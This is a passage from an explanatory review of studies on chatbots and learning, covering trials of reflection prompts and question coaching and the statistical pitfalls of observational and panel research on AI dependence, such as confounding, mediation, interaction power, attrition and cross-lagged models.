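People who received notes also scored about five percentage points higher on the unaided test, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 points lower to 10.7 points higher. The planned analysis tested only for an improvement and gave p = 0.030. Testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.06, so this is moderate evidence at best. People who received only the notes got 67 percent right, about the same as the 65 percent for people who had practised without AI.

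The gain in test scores is surprisingly large given how little behaviour changed. On average, the notes reduced delegation by less than half a problem out of nine, while scores rose by about a third of a question out of six. It seems unlikely that so little extra practice produced the whole gain. Better concentration may account for some of it, or chance may have exaggerated it.

Using the assistant less wasn't enough to improve learning. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. They consulted the assistant on fewer problems but did no better on the test.

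The notes had no detectable effect on self-monitoring, meaning how well participants predicted their scores and told their right answers from their wrong ones. Before the test, participants predicted how many of the six questions they would get right, and during it they rated their confidence in each answer. On average, every group underestimated its score by between half a question and one question.

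People can apparently delegate less to the chatbot without becoming better judges of what they know. Delegating less may be enough if the benefit comes from doing the work. But users who still can't tell what they have understood may go back to delegating when the notes stop, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether they do.

Maier and colleagues tested whether the notes worked better for some people than for others. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, delegated less and did better on the test. For each extra point on a five-point scale of this trait, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high. The notes multiplied this ratio by an estimated 0.80, which would narrow the gap, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.47 to 1.36. The result is therefore consistent with the notes eliminating the advantage of people who enjoy thinking,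 or with increasing it to odds 2.6 times as high per point.

The tests for trust in AI and for confidence in doing fractions without it were also inconclusive. The researchers correctly write that they found no evidence that the notes helped already advantaged users more, but they also found no evidence that the notes narrowed the gap.

### Help with asking questions

Another approach is to improve the user's question before the chatbot answers it. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an add-on of the same name with 40 university students learning web programming. All the students had a short lesson on asking good questions, then used a chatbot for two programming tasks. For half of them, the add-on rated every question and prompted them to rewrite vague ones by choosing a concept, such as loops, and a kind of help, such as a hint or an example.

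HelpCoach users soon asked better questions without being corrected. In the second task, 65 percent of their first drafts named both a concept and a kind of help, compared with 34 percent in the other group.

Both groups took the same six-question knowledge test before the tasks, right afterwards and a week later. Right after the tasks, HelpCoach users got 1.9 more questions right than before and the others got 1.2 more, a difference that could be due to chance. A week later, HelpCoach users were still 1.9 questions above their starting score, while the others were only 0.3 above theirs. The difference between the groups at that point was about 1.1 standard deviations (p = 0.006).

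An effect that large would be extraordinary, and a bigger study would probably find a smaller one. Only 30 students came back for the last test, 17 from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other. The HelpCoach group had also started lower, with an average of 3.0 against 3.5, which gave it more room to improve. Adding the gains to those averages gives final scores of roughly 4.9 and 3.8, a difference of about 1.1 questions, compared with a difference of 1.6 in the gains.

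The explanation is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues expected specific questions to produce narrower answers that left students more to work out, but the chatbot's help was no more targeted in the HelpCoach group. One participant complained that it gave the full answer when they asked for a hint. The researchers suggest that working out what to ask may itself help people learn. That would support the idea that a chatbot can prompt useful reflection, but the study didn't test this explanation.

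It is also unclear whether students became more reflective in general. When everyone did a third task without HelpCoach, the students who had used it before still asked a higher proportion of specific questions (44 versus 32 percent), but that difference could be due to chance. Their ratings of their own study habits didn't improve more than the other group's.

The study's main analysis compares group averages, and 30 students would be too few to say much about who benefited. One student thought HelpCoach would be "rather useless" to people who already knew the subject, which suggests that beginners would gain most. But another pointed out that naming the right concept takes some understanding of the topic, which complete beginners don't have.

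### Reaching the users who need it

Prompts to reflect can only help people who respond to them. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, gave 25 psychotherapy students different review activities after they practised with simulated patients. When the activity asked students to reflect on particular things they had said, they completed it after only 16 of 88 sessions. If reflective students are the most likely to answer such prompts, optional reflection could widen the gap between them and other students.

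Students rated reflection on particular replies combined with AI feedback as most useful, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without feedback. Asking strong questions was one of the skills the course was teaching, but they asked fewer of them in their next session. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques.

Furniturewala and colleagues reported differences between users even though their political tutor also prompted users to think. Those differences might have been larger with a plain chatbot.

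*Tutor CoPilot* (2025) reports a more promising pattern from a randomised trial with over 700 human tutors and 1,000 students. An AI system advised the tutors during lessons, and their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points among students of lower-rated tutors, as one would expect if the advice made up for differences in skill. However, those differences were between tutors, and a student doesn't have to be reflective to benefit from a tutor who has received better advice.

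Schools could also narrow a gap by giving a helpful chatbot only to the students who are behind, even if its design worked equally well for everyone. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* argues that AI mentoring can help such students manage their own learning if it refuses to supply answers and emphasises strategy and reflection. If all students had the same chatbot, though, it would have to help the weaker ones more to narrow the gap.

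Showing that a chatbot's design makes up for differences between users would take a much larger experiment. The difference between a design's effects in two halves of a sample is twice as uncertain as its average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people. Maier and colleagues barely detected the average effect of their notes with 558 people. They would therefore need around 2,200 to detect an equally large difference in the notes' effect between more and less reflective users, and around 8,900 to detect a difference half that size.

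## What observational and panel studies can and cannot show

Trials with thousands of participants are rare, so much of the evidence on long use and on which users benefit comes from cheaper research. In an observational study, researchers record what people choose to do instead of assigning them to do it. In a panel study, they survey or test the same people several times, in rounds called waves. Both designs are limited because people who use chatbots a lot differ from people who don't.

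### When users decide how long to talk

Users nearly always choose how long a conversation lasts. In the invented study below, length has no effect on learning. Users learn more when the topic interests them, but only if they are reflective users, who think harder about things that interest them.

| User | Turns | Gain in test items |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective, interested | 10 | 3 |
| Reflective, uninterested | 4 | 1 |
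| Unreflective, interested | 10 | 1 |
| Unreflective, uninterested | 4 | 1 |

A researcher who hasn't measured interest could wrongly conclude that longer conversations help only reflective users. Reflective users who talk for six more turns gain two more items, a slope of 0.33 items per turn, while the slope for unreflective users is 0. But the interested reflective users would have gained 3 items even if the chatbot had stopped them after four turns, so a designer who got everyone to talk for ten turns would not increase anyone's gain.

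To solve this problem, the researcher would have to control for both interest and interest × reflectiveness. Controlling for interest alone assumes that it raises everyone's gain by the same amount, whereas here it helps only reflective users. Furniturewala and colleagues didn't control for interest in the issue, so it could explain their finding that longer conversations went with larger gains only among some users.

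Their data might allow a better comparison, because many participants had more than one conversation. Comparing each person's long conversations with their short ones would control for stable traits such as education. The published model gives each person their own average gain, but that alone doesn't restrict the comparison of lengths to the same person's conversations. Even a within-person comparison wouldn't account for interest in the topic, since someone who finds crime more interesting than air quality may both talk and learn more about it.

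Setting a minimum conversation length helps a little. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 266 participants to a standard chatbot, a personalised one, or a written statement with the option of searching the web. Those assigned to a chatbot debated a controversial topic with it for at least ten minutes, which kept bored participants from leaving after two messages. The third group showed what happened without a chat. But everyone who chatted had the same minimum, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer conversation would have added. It also measured opinions, which barely changed, rather than knowledge.

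A neater solution is to randomise when the chatbot offers to stop. Suppose users who get an early offer take 5 turns on average and gain 1.5 items, while users who get a late one take 9 turns and gain 1.9. The four extra turns add 0.4 items, or 0.1 per turn, for people whose stopping point depends on the offer. Researchers could repeat the calculation for people with high and low political efficacy. The offer must affect learning only by changing the number of turns. Furniturewala and colleagues' chatbot summarised the discussion when it offered to stop, which could help people remember it. Both groups would therefore need the same summary.

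### Why a statistical path isn't a mechanism

Mediation analysis needs stronger assumptions than a simple comparison. Suppose rich explanations make users more engaged, and engaged users learn more. The indirect effect is the part of the gain that comes from the change in engagement. If Y is a user's gain and M is their engagement, it equals

Y(rich, M(rich)) − Y(rich, M(brief))

The first term is what a person gains from rich explanations when they are as engaged as those explanations make them. The second is what the same person would gain from rich explanations if they were only as engaged as brief explanations would have made them. Nobody can observe the second situation, so researchers must infer it from other people.

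That inference depends on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

- Among people with the same measured background, who gets rich explanations must be unrelated to how engaged they would become or how much they would learn.
- Among people with the same background who got the same kind of explanation, who becomes engaged must be unrelated to how much they would learn at any given level of engagement.

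Randomly assigning explanations takes care of the first part but not the second. The background measures must also be taken before the conversation. If rich explanations made some users trust the chatbot more, and trust affected both engagement and learning, controlling for trust wouldn't fix the analysis.

A hypothetical experiment shows how mediation analysis can find effects that don't exist. Researchers randomly assign explanations, and rich ones raise engagement by 0.5 standard deviations, but neither explanations nor engagement affects learning. People who already care about politics are more engaged and also learn more, so among people who got the same explanations, each extra standard deviation of engagement goes with 0.4 more learning. Mediation analysis multiplies 0.5 by 0.4, which gives a benefit of 0.2 through engagement. Because explanations made no difference to learning overall,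 it also gives a direct harm of −0.2.

In Furniturewala and colleagues' study, how much the chatbot explained and how engaged the user was were both free to vary. Explanation could have affected engagement, but engagement could also have affected explanation, because the chatbot was instructed to answer short or vague replies with a nudging question. Disengaged users would therefore tend to get more questions and proportionally less explanation. The researchers measured explanation and engagement over the whole conversation, so the totals don't show which came first.

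They also say that they chose the mediator for each outcome partly on "empirical support". They used insight words for confidence and the broader engagement score for knowledge. If they tried several mediators and kept those with the strongest links, the published p-values would be too small.

Manipulating the mediator gives better evidence. For example, researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of users to restate each explanation in their own words. If those users learned more, that would show that restating helps. The reason could be engagement, but it could also be that restating gives people practice at remembering.

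### How many people are behind the numbers

Furniturewala and colleagues' study covers 397 conversations from 152 people. Each person has one political efficacy score, however many conversations they had, so the data contain only 152 scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 24 people are more than one standard deviation above average, and another 24 are that far below.

Conversations by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a conversation by someone new. The design effect measures this loss:

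design effect = 1 + (conversations per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in gains that comes from differences between people. If we assume it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (2.61 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.48. For estimating an average gain, the 397 conversations would then give about as much information as 268 conversations with different people, and the margin of error would be 22 percent wider than the raw count suggests. A multilevel model allows for this automatically, but readers who look only at the headline number will overestimate the precision of the estimate.

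Estimating an interaction, such as a difference in a treatment's effect between two groups, takes much more data than estimating the average effect. Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment's average effect. The true effect must then be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If the effect differs between two equally large groups by half the average effect, the standard error of that difference is twice as large as that of the average effect. The study would therefore need 16 times the sample size to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

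| | Average effect | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| True size | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Standard error | 1 | 2 |
| Size divided by standard error | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a significant result | 80% | 10% |

The standard error doubles because the average effect compares two halves of the sample, while the interaction compares four quarters. With N people and a standard deviation of σ in the outcome, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. To raise the ratio of the interaction to its standard error from 0.7 to 2.8, researchers must make the standard error four times smaller. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they need 4², or 16, times as many people.

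Gelman also simulated studies this weak. The statistically significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors when the true effect was 0.7, so they were over three times too large. A significant interaction in a small study may therefore be real but greatly exaggerated.

The factor of 16 depends on how much the groups differ. In a 2023 post of almost the same title, Gelman works through other cases in which the average effect is always 20:

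| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Sample needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 16 times as large |
| 30 | 10 | 4 times as large |
| 40 | 0 | The same size |

A study of ordinary size could confirm the strongest version of the claim, that long conversations help only reflective users. The more plausible version, that reflective users benefit somewhat more than others, is much harder to test.

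The blog Data Colada reaches similar conclusions by considering a first study that finds an effect in one set of circumstances and a second that adds a condition expected to remove the effect. If the first study had an 80 percent chance of success, the second has only a 51 percent chance with the same number of people per group, even if the effect disappears completely. If the effect shrinks by 70 percent, the second study needs 800 people when the first had 100.

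Published interactions are common despite all this. Data Colada's leading suspicion is that researchers find many of them by searching after the fact, and it jokingly gives the example of rescuing a p-value of 0.14 by splitting the sample by father's age. Researchers who study chatbots have plenty of traits to search through. Gelman advises researchers to consider interactions without expecting a single study to settle them.

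### What the scores measure

Word counts create a separate problem when researchers combine them with conversation length. Suppose reflective people gain more from conversations of any length. In a chat of three messages, or about 36 words, luck in word choice might account for four fifths of the variation in insight scores, and real differences between people for one fifth. A chat of twelve messages has four times as many words, which cuts the variation due to luck to a quarter of what it was, so real differences account for half of the total.

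The link between insight scores and gains would then look two and a half times as steep in the long chats as in the short ones. A regression would suggest that reflective people benefit more from longer chats, when the only difference was that reflectiveness was measured more accurately in them. This could partly explain Furniturewala and colleagues' result for insight, but not their result for political efficacy, which they measured with a questionnaire. Testing reflectiveness before the chat would remove the problem.

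Knowledge tests have weaknesses too, especially when the chatbot has access to the questions. Researchers could withhold half of them. If users then correctly answered 3 more of the questions the chatbot had, but no more of the others, they would have learned some answers but little else about the issue.

A comparison group that takes both tests without chatting shows how much scores change through repetition and through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose the average on a ten-item test is 5 and the correlation between two attempts is 0.6. People who scored 3 the first time will average 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.8 the second time, even if nobody has learned anything, and people who scored 7 will average 6.2. A study without a comparison group could report that the chatbot raised weak users' scores by 0.8 points and lowered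 strong users' scores by the same amount.

Sorting people by their first score is especially risky for this reason. Studies that do this, such as Strömberg and colleagues' comparison of high and low achievers, need to include non-users who started at the same level. Sorting people by a separate questionnaire, such as one on political confidence, is safer because good luck on a knowledge test doesn't make someone more confident about politics in general.

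Measures of chatbot use are often no better. Students in Contractor and Reyes's study underreported drafting with AI, and someone asked about the past six months has much more to remember than someone asked about the past half-hour. Ru points out that even an accurate count can miss a change in how people divide the work with AI. For example, a student who asks ten questions a week all year might shift from requesting explanations to requesting essays, and a survey of frequency would record no change.

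### Who stays in a panel

People who drop out of a panel may differ from those who stay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 (37 percent) completed the second about a year later.

The results are consistent with very different conclusions because 743 people dropped out. If a fifth of those who returned, or 88 people, had come to feel worse, the true figure for the original group could be anywhere from 7 percent (if nobody who dropped out felt worse) to 70 percent (if everyone who dropped out did). Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the returning users where in that range the figure falls.

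The researchers used a Heckman correction, which first models who returns and then adjusts the main results for unmeasured influences on returning. It works best when researchers know of something that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome, such as a randomly timed reminder. Otherwise, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the data.

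The researchers also kept 108 people who had stopped using chatbots and recorded their use at the second survey as zero. This is better than dropping them, because people who quit matter to any account of dependence. But it treats someone who quit the day before the survey the same as someone who quit ten months earlier. The main results were consistent when the researchers analysed only the 331 people still using chatbots.

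Low dropout is reassuring, but it can still bias a panel study's results. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence* kept 1,108 of 1,212 employees over three surveys. Those who dropped out had started with much the same AI dependence and engagement at work as those who stayed. But leaving the job was one of the main reasons for dropping out, and people who quit a job have often lost interest in it since their last survey, which a comparison of first answers can't detect.

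Some samples grow instead, and average use can rise when newcomers join, even if nobody has changed their habits. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Huemmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI use in an academic setting for six months, with 21 people in one wave and 36 in another.

### Which came first

A link between heavy use and poor skills could mean that AI weakens skills or that people with weak skills turn to AI. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) cites evidence that fits each account, including surveys in which heavier users show weaker critical thinking and a study in which students less disposed to think critically rely on AI more readily. Milton and colleagues found that young adults who used chatbots to improve their abilities were more likely to feel dependent. They may have used chatbots more because they were ambitious, or they may have already felt dependent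 and been trying to get their skills back.

Measuring a supposed cause before its supposed effect doesn't show which came first. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* measured AI dependence in November 2025, self-esteem in February 2026 and distress in May 2026, among 865 Chinese undergraduates. A student who was distressed in May could have been just as distressed before November, and turned to AI because of it. The paper acknowledges that measuring each variable once can't show change within a person or establish causes.

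In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) also spread their questions over three waves, asking 589 students and early-career workers about two ways of using AI. They call these dependent offloading (letting AI do the core thinking) and autonomous offloading (using AI to develop one's own thinking). People who did more dependent offloading tended to hand over more decisions to AI and enjoy their work less. Both were associated with lower self-ratings of creativity, judgment and ability to work alone.

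Those ratings are people's perceptions of their own skills, which nobody tested. A person who has read that AI damages thinking may rate their own thinking lower, while someone whose work has improved with AI's help may not notice a real loss of skill. Zhu, Li and colleagues present their findings as associations. The two ways of using AI were almost uncorrelated (0.08), which may be the study's most useful result, because a survey that measures only how much people offload would mix two quite different habits.

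It is better to measure every variable at every wave. A cross-lagged panel model can then use confidence and AI reliance in February, for example, to predict each of them in April. If higher reliance in February predicts lower confidence in April, even after the model accounts for confidence in February, reliance may lower confidence, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that this conclusion can be wrong, because the model mixes stable differences between people with changes within each person. The following example uses invented figures to show how.

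Suppose every student has a fixed usual level of reliance on AI and a fixed usual level of confidence. The two levels have a correlation of −0.5, so students who rely more on AI tend to be less confident. Answers vary at random from one survey to the next, so usual levels explain only 60 percent of the variation in either score. Nothing a student does in February affects anything in April.

The observed correlation between reliance and confidence is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, whether researchers measure the two in the same month or in different months. February's confidence correlates with April's at 0.6. The model's estimate of the effect of reliance on later confidence is therefore

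(−0.3 − (−0.3 × 0.6)) / (1 − 0.3²) = −0.12 / 0.91 = −0.13

The estimate for the effect of confidence on later reliance is also −0.13. With about 390 students, both estimates would be around three standard errors from zero, so a researcher would report that reliance and confidence each reduce the other. Both estimates differ from zero only because a single survey is an imperfect guide to a student's usual confidence, and the student's reliance on AI gives further information about it.

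Hamaker and colleagues propose an alternative that separates each score into the person's own average and the departure from it at that wave. Researchers can then test whether a student who relies on AI more than usual in February is less confident than usual in April. This random-intercept model needs at least three waves, so researchers can't fit it to a two-wave panel.

*Three-wave cross-lagged model on the correlations between critical thinking skills* (2024), an early panel study of AI and writing, followed 204 learners of English, who took a critical thinking test, answered a questionnaire on self-directed learning and did a writing task. Critical thinking and self-directed learning predicted each other over time, but each was linked to AI-assisted writing in only one direction. Unless the model separated each student's usual level from changes over time, the same pattern could appear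 because some students were better at all three throughout.

Self-directed learning also changed the link between critical thinking and AI-assisted writing at two of the three measurement times. That alone doesn't show that its influence faded by the third. The paper suggests that using AI critically and independently can reduce over-reliance, but none of its three measures measured over-reliance.

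A newer panel study, *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (Du and Yu, 2026), uses the random-intercept model. It surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature up to four times between February and November 2025. Students rated how much they relied on AI for creative writing and how confident they were in their own ability to write poems, prose and stories.

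When a student's confidence fell below its usual level, their reliance on AI tended to be higher than usual at the next survey (a standardised effect of −0.276, p < 0.001). Reliance predicted later confidence much more weakly (−0.085, p = 0.072). There is therefore better evidence that self-doubt leads students to rely on AI than that relying on AI makes them doubt themselves, which weakens the case for the offloading cycle.

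This result doesn't refute the cycle, though. The standard error of the weaker path gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.18 to 0.01, so the true effect could be zero or two thirds as large as the effect in the other direction. Du and Yu estimate that their study had only a 53 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they found, and that a sample of about 700 students would raise that chance to 80 percent. They rightly refuse to treat the result as evidence that AI leaves confidence intact. Confidence also differs from ability, so a student's writing could get worse without either rating changing.

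The random-intercept model removes only stable differences between people. A harsh mark in March, for example, could lower a student's confidence by April and still be increasing their use of AI in September. Du and Yu recommend building students' confidence early in a course, but nobody in the study received extra help with confidence, so the benefit of doing this remains a prediction.

The data are also unusually steady. Average reliance was 2.96 or 2.97 on a five-point scale at all four waves, although random variation alone would typically move it by about 0.04 from one wave to the next. Students' familiarity with AI was almost unrelated to how much they relied on it. Both oddities are good reasons to repeat the study elsewhere, though neither proves that anything is wrong.

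Some psychologists still defend the older model as better suited to common psychological questions, a view Lucas disputes in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023). Du and Yu cite concerns that the newer model gives imprecise estimates when a study has few waves. In their data, for example, they couldn't tell whether students who generally relied more on AI were generally less confident. The estimated correlation was −0.34, but it wasn't clearly different from zero (p = 0.133).

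### Natural use and changing chatbots

These studies can still observe things that trials rarely can. Character.AI's users had chosen the app, talked about whatever they liked and were free to leave, and some of them left. A trial that pays people to chat for ten minutes a day shows little about who would have started without the money. School records can cover years of ordinary homework, with no experimenter deciding what students ask the chatbot to do.

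Panel studies can also suggest what to test next. To follow up Du and Yu's result, researchers could give a random half of a class early practice and feedback on stories written without AI, then check whether those students later rely on AI less. They could follow up Milton and colleagues' findings on frequency and session length by giving everyone forty minutes a week, some in one session and others in eight short ones.

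*Borrowed or kept?* treats the surveys as suggestive, then examines how well people reason unaided after either producing their own answer before using AI or adopting AI's answer directly.

Long studies are also harder to interpret because chatbots change while they are under way. Du and Yu didn't record which AI tools their students used. A student who reported the same reliance in February and November may have been using a much more capable model by November and getting very different help from it.

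A survey taken at a single time cannot easily separate the effect of long use from the effect of particular models. In a survey from June 2025, anyone with two years' experience started with the models of 2023, which someone with two months' experience had never used. If the experienced users have weaker skills, the cause could be two years of delegation or bad habits formed with an early chatbot.

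Researchers can partly separate the effect of users' experience from the effect of changes in the models by comparing people who had used AI for the same length of time at different dates, as Strömberg and colleagues did. But these groups can also differ in other ways, because teachers may have adapted in the meantime. Recording which model was used in each conversation would help, as would randomly assigning some users an older model during the panel.
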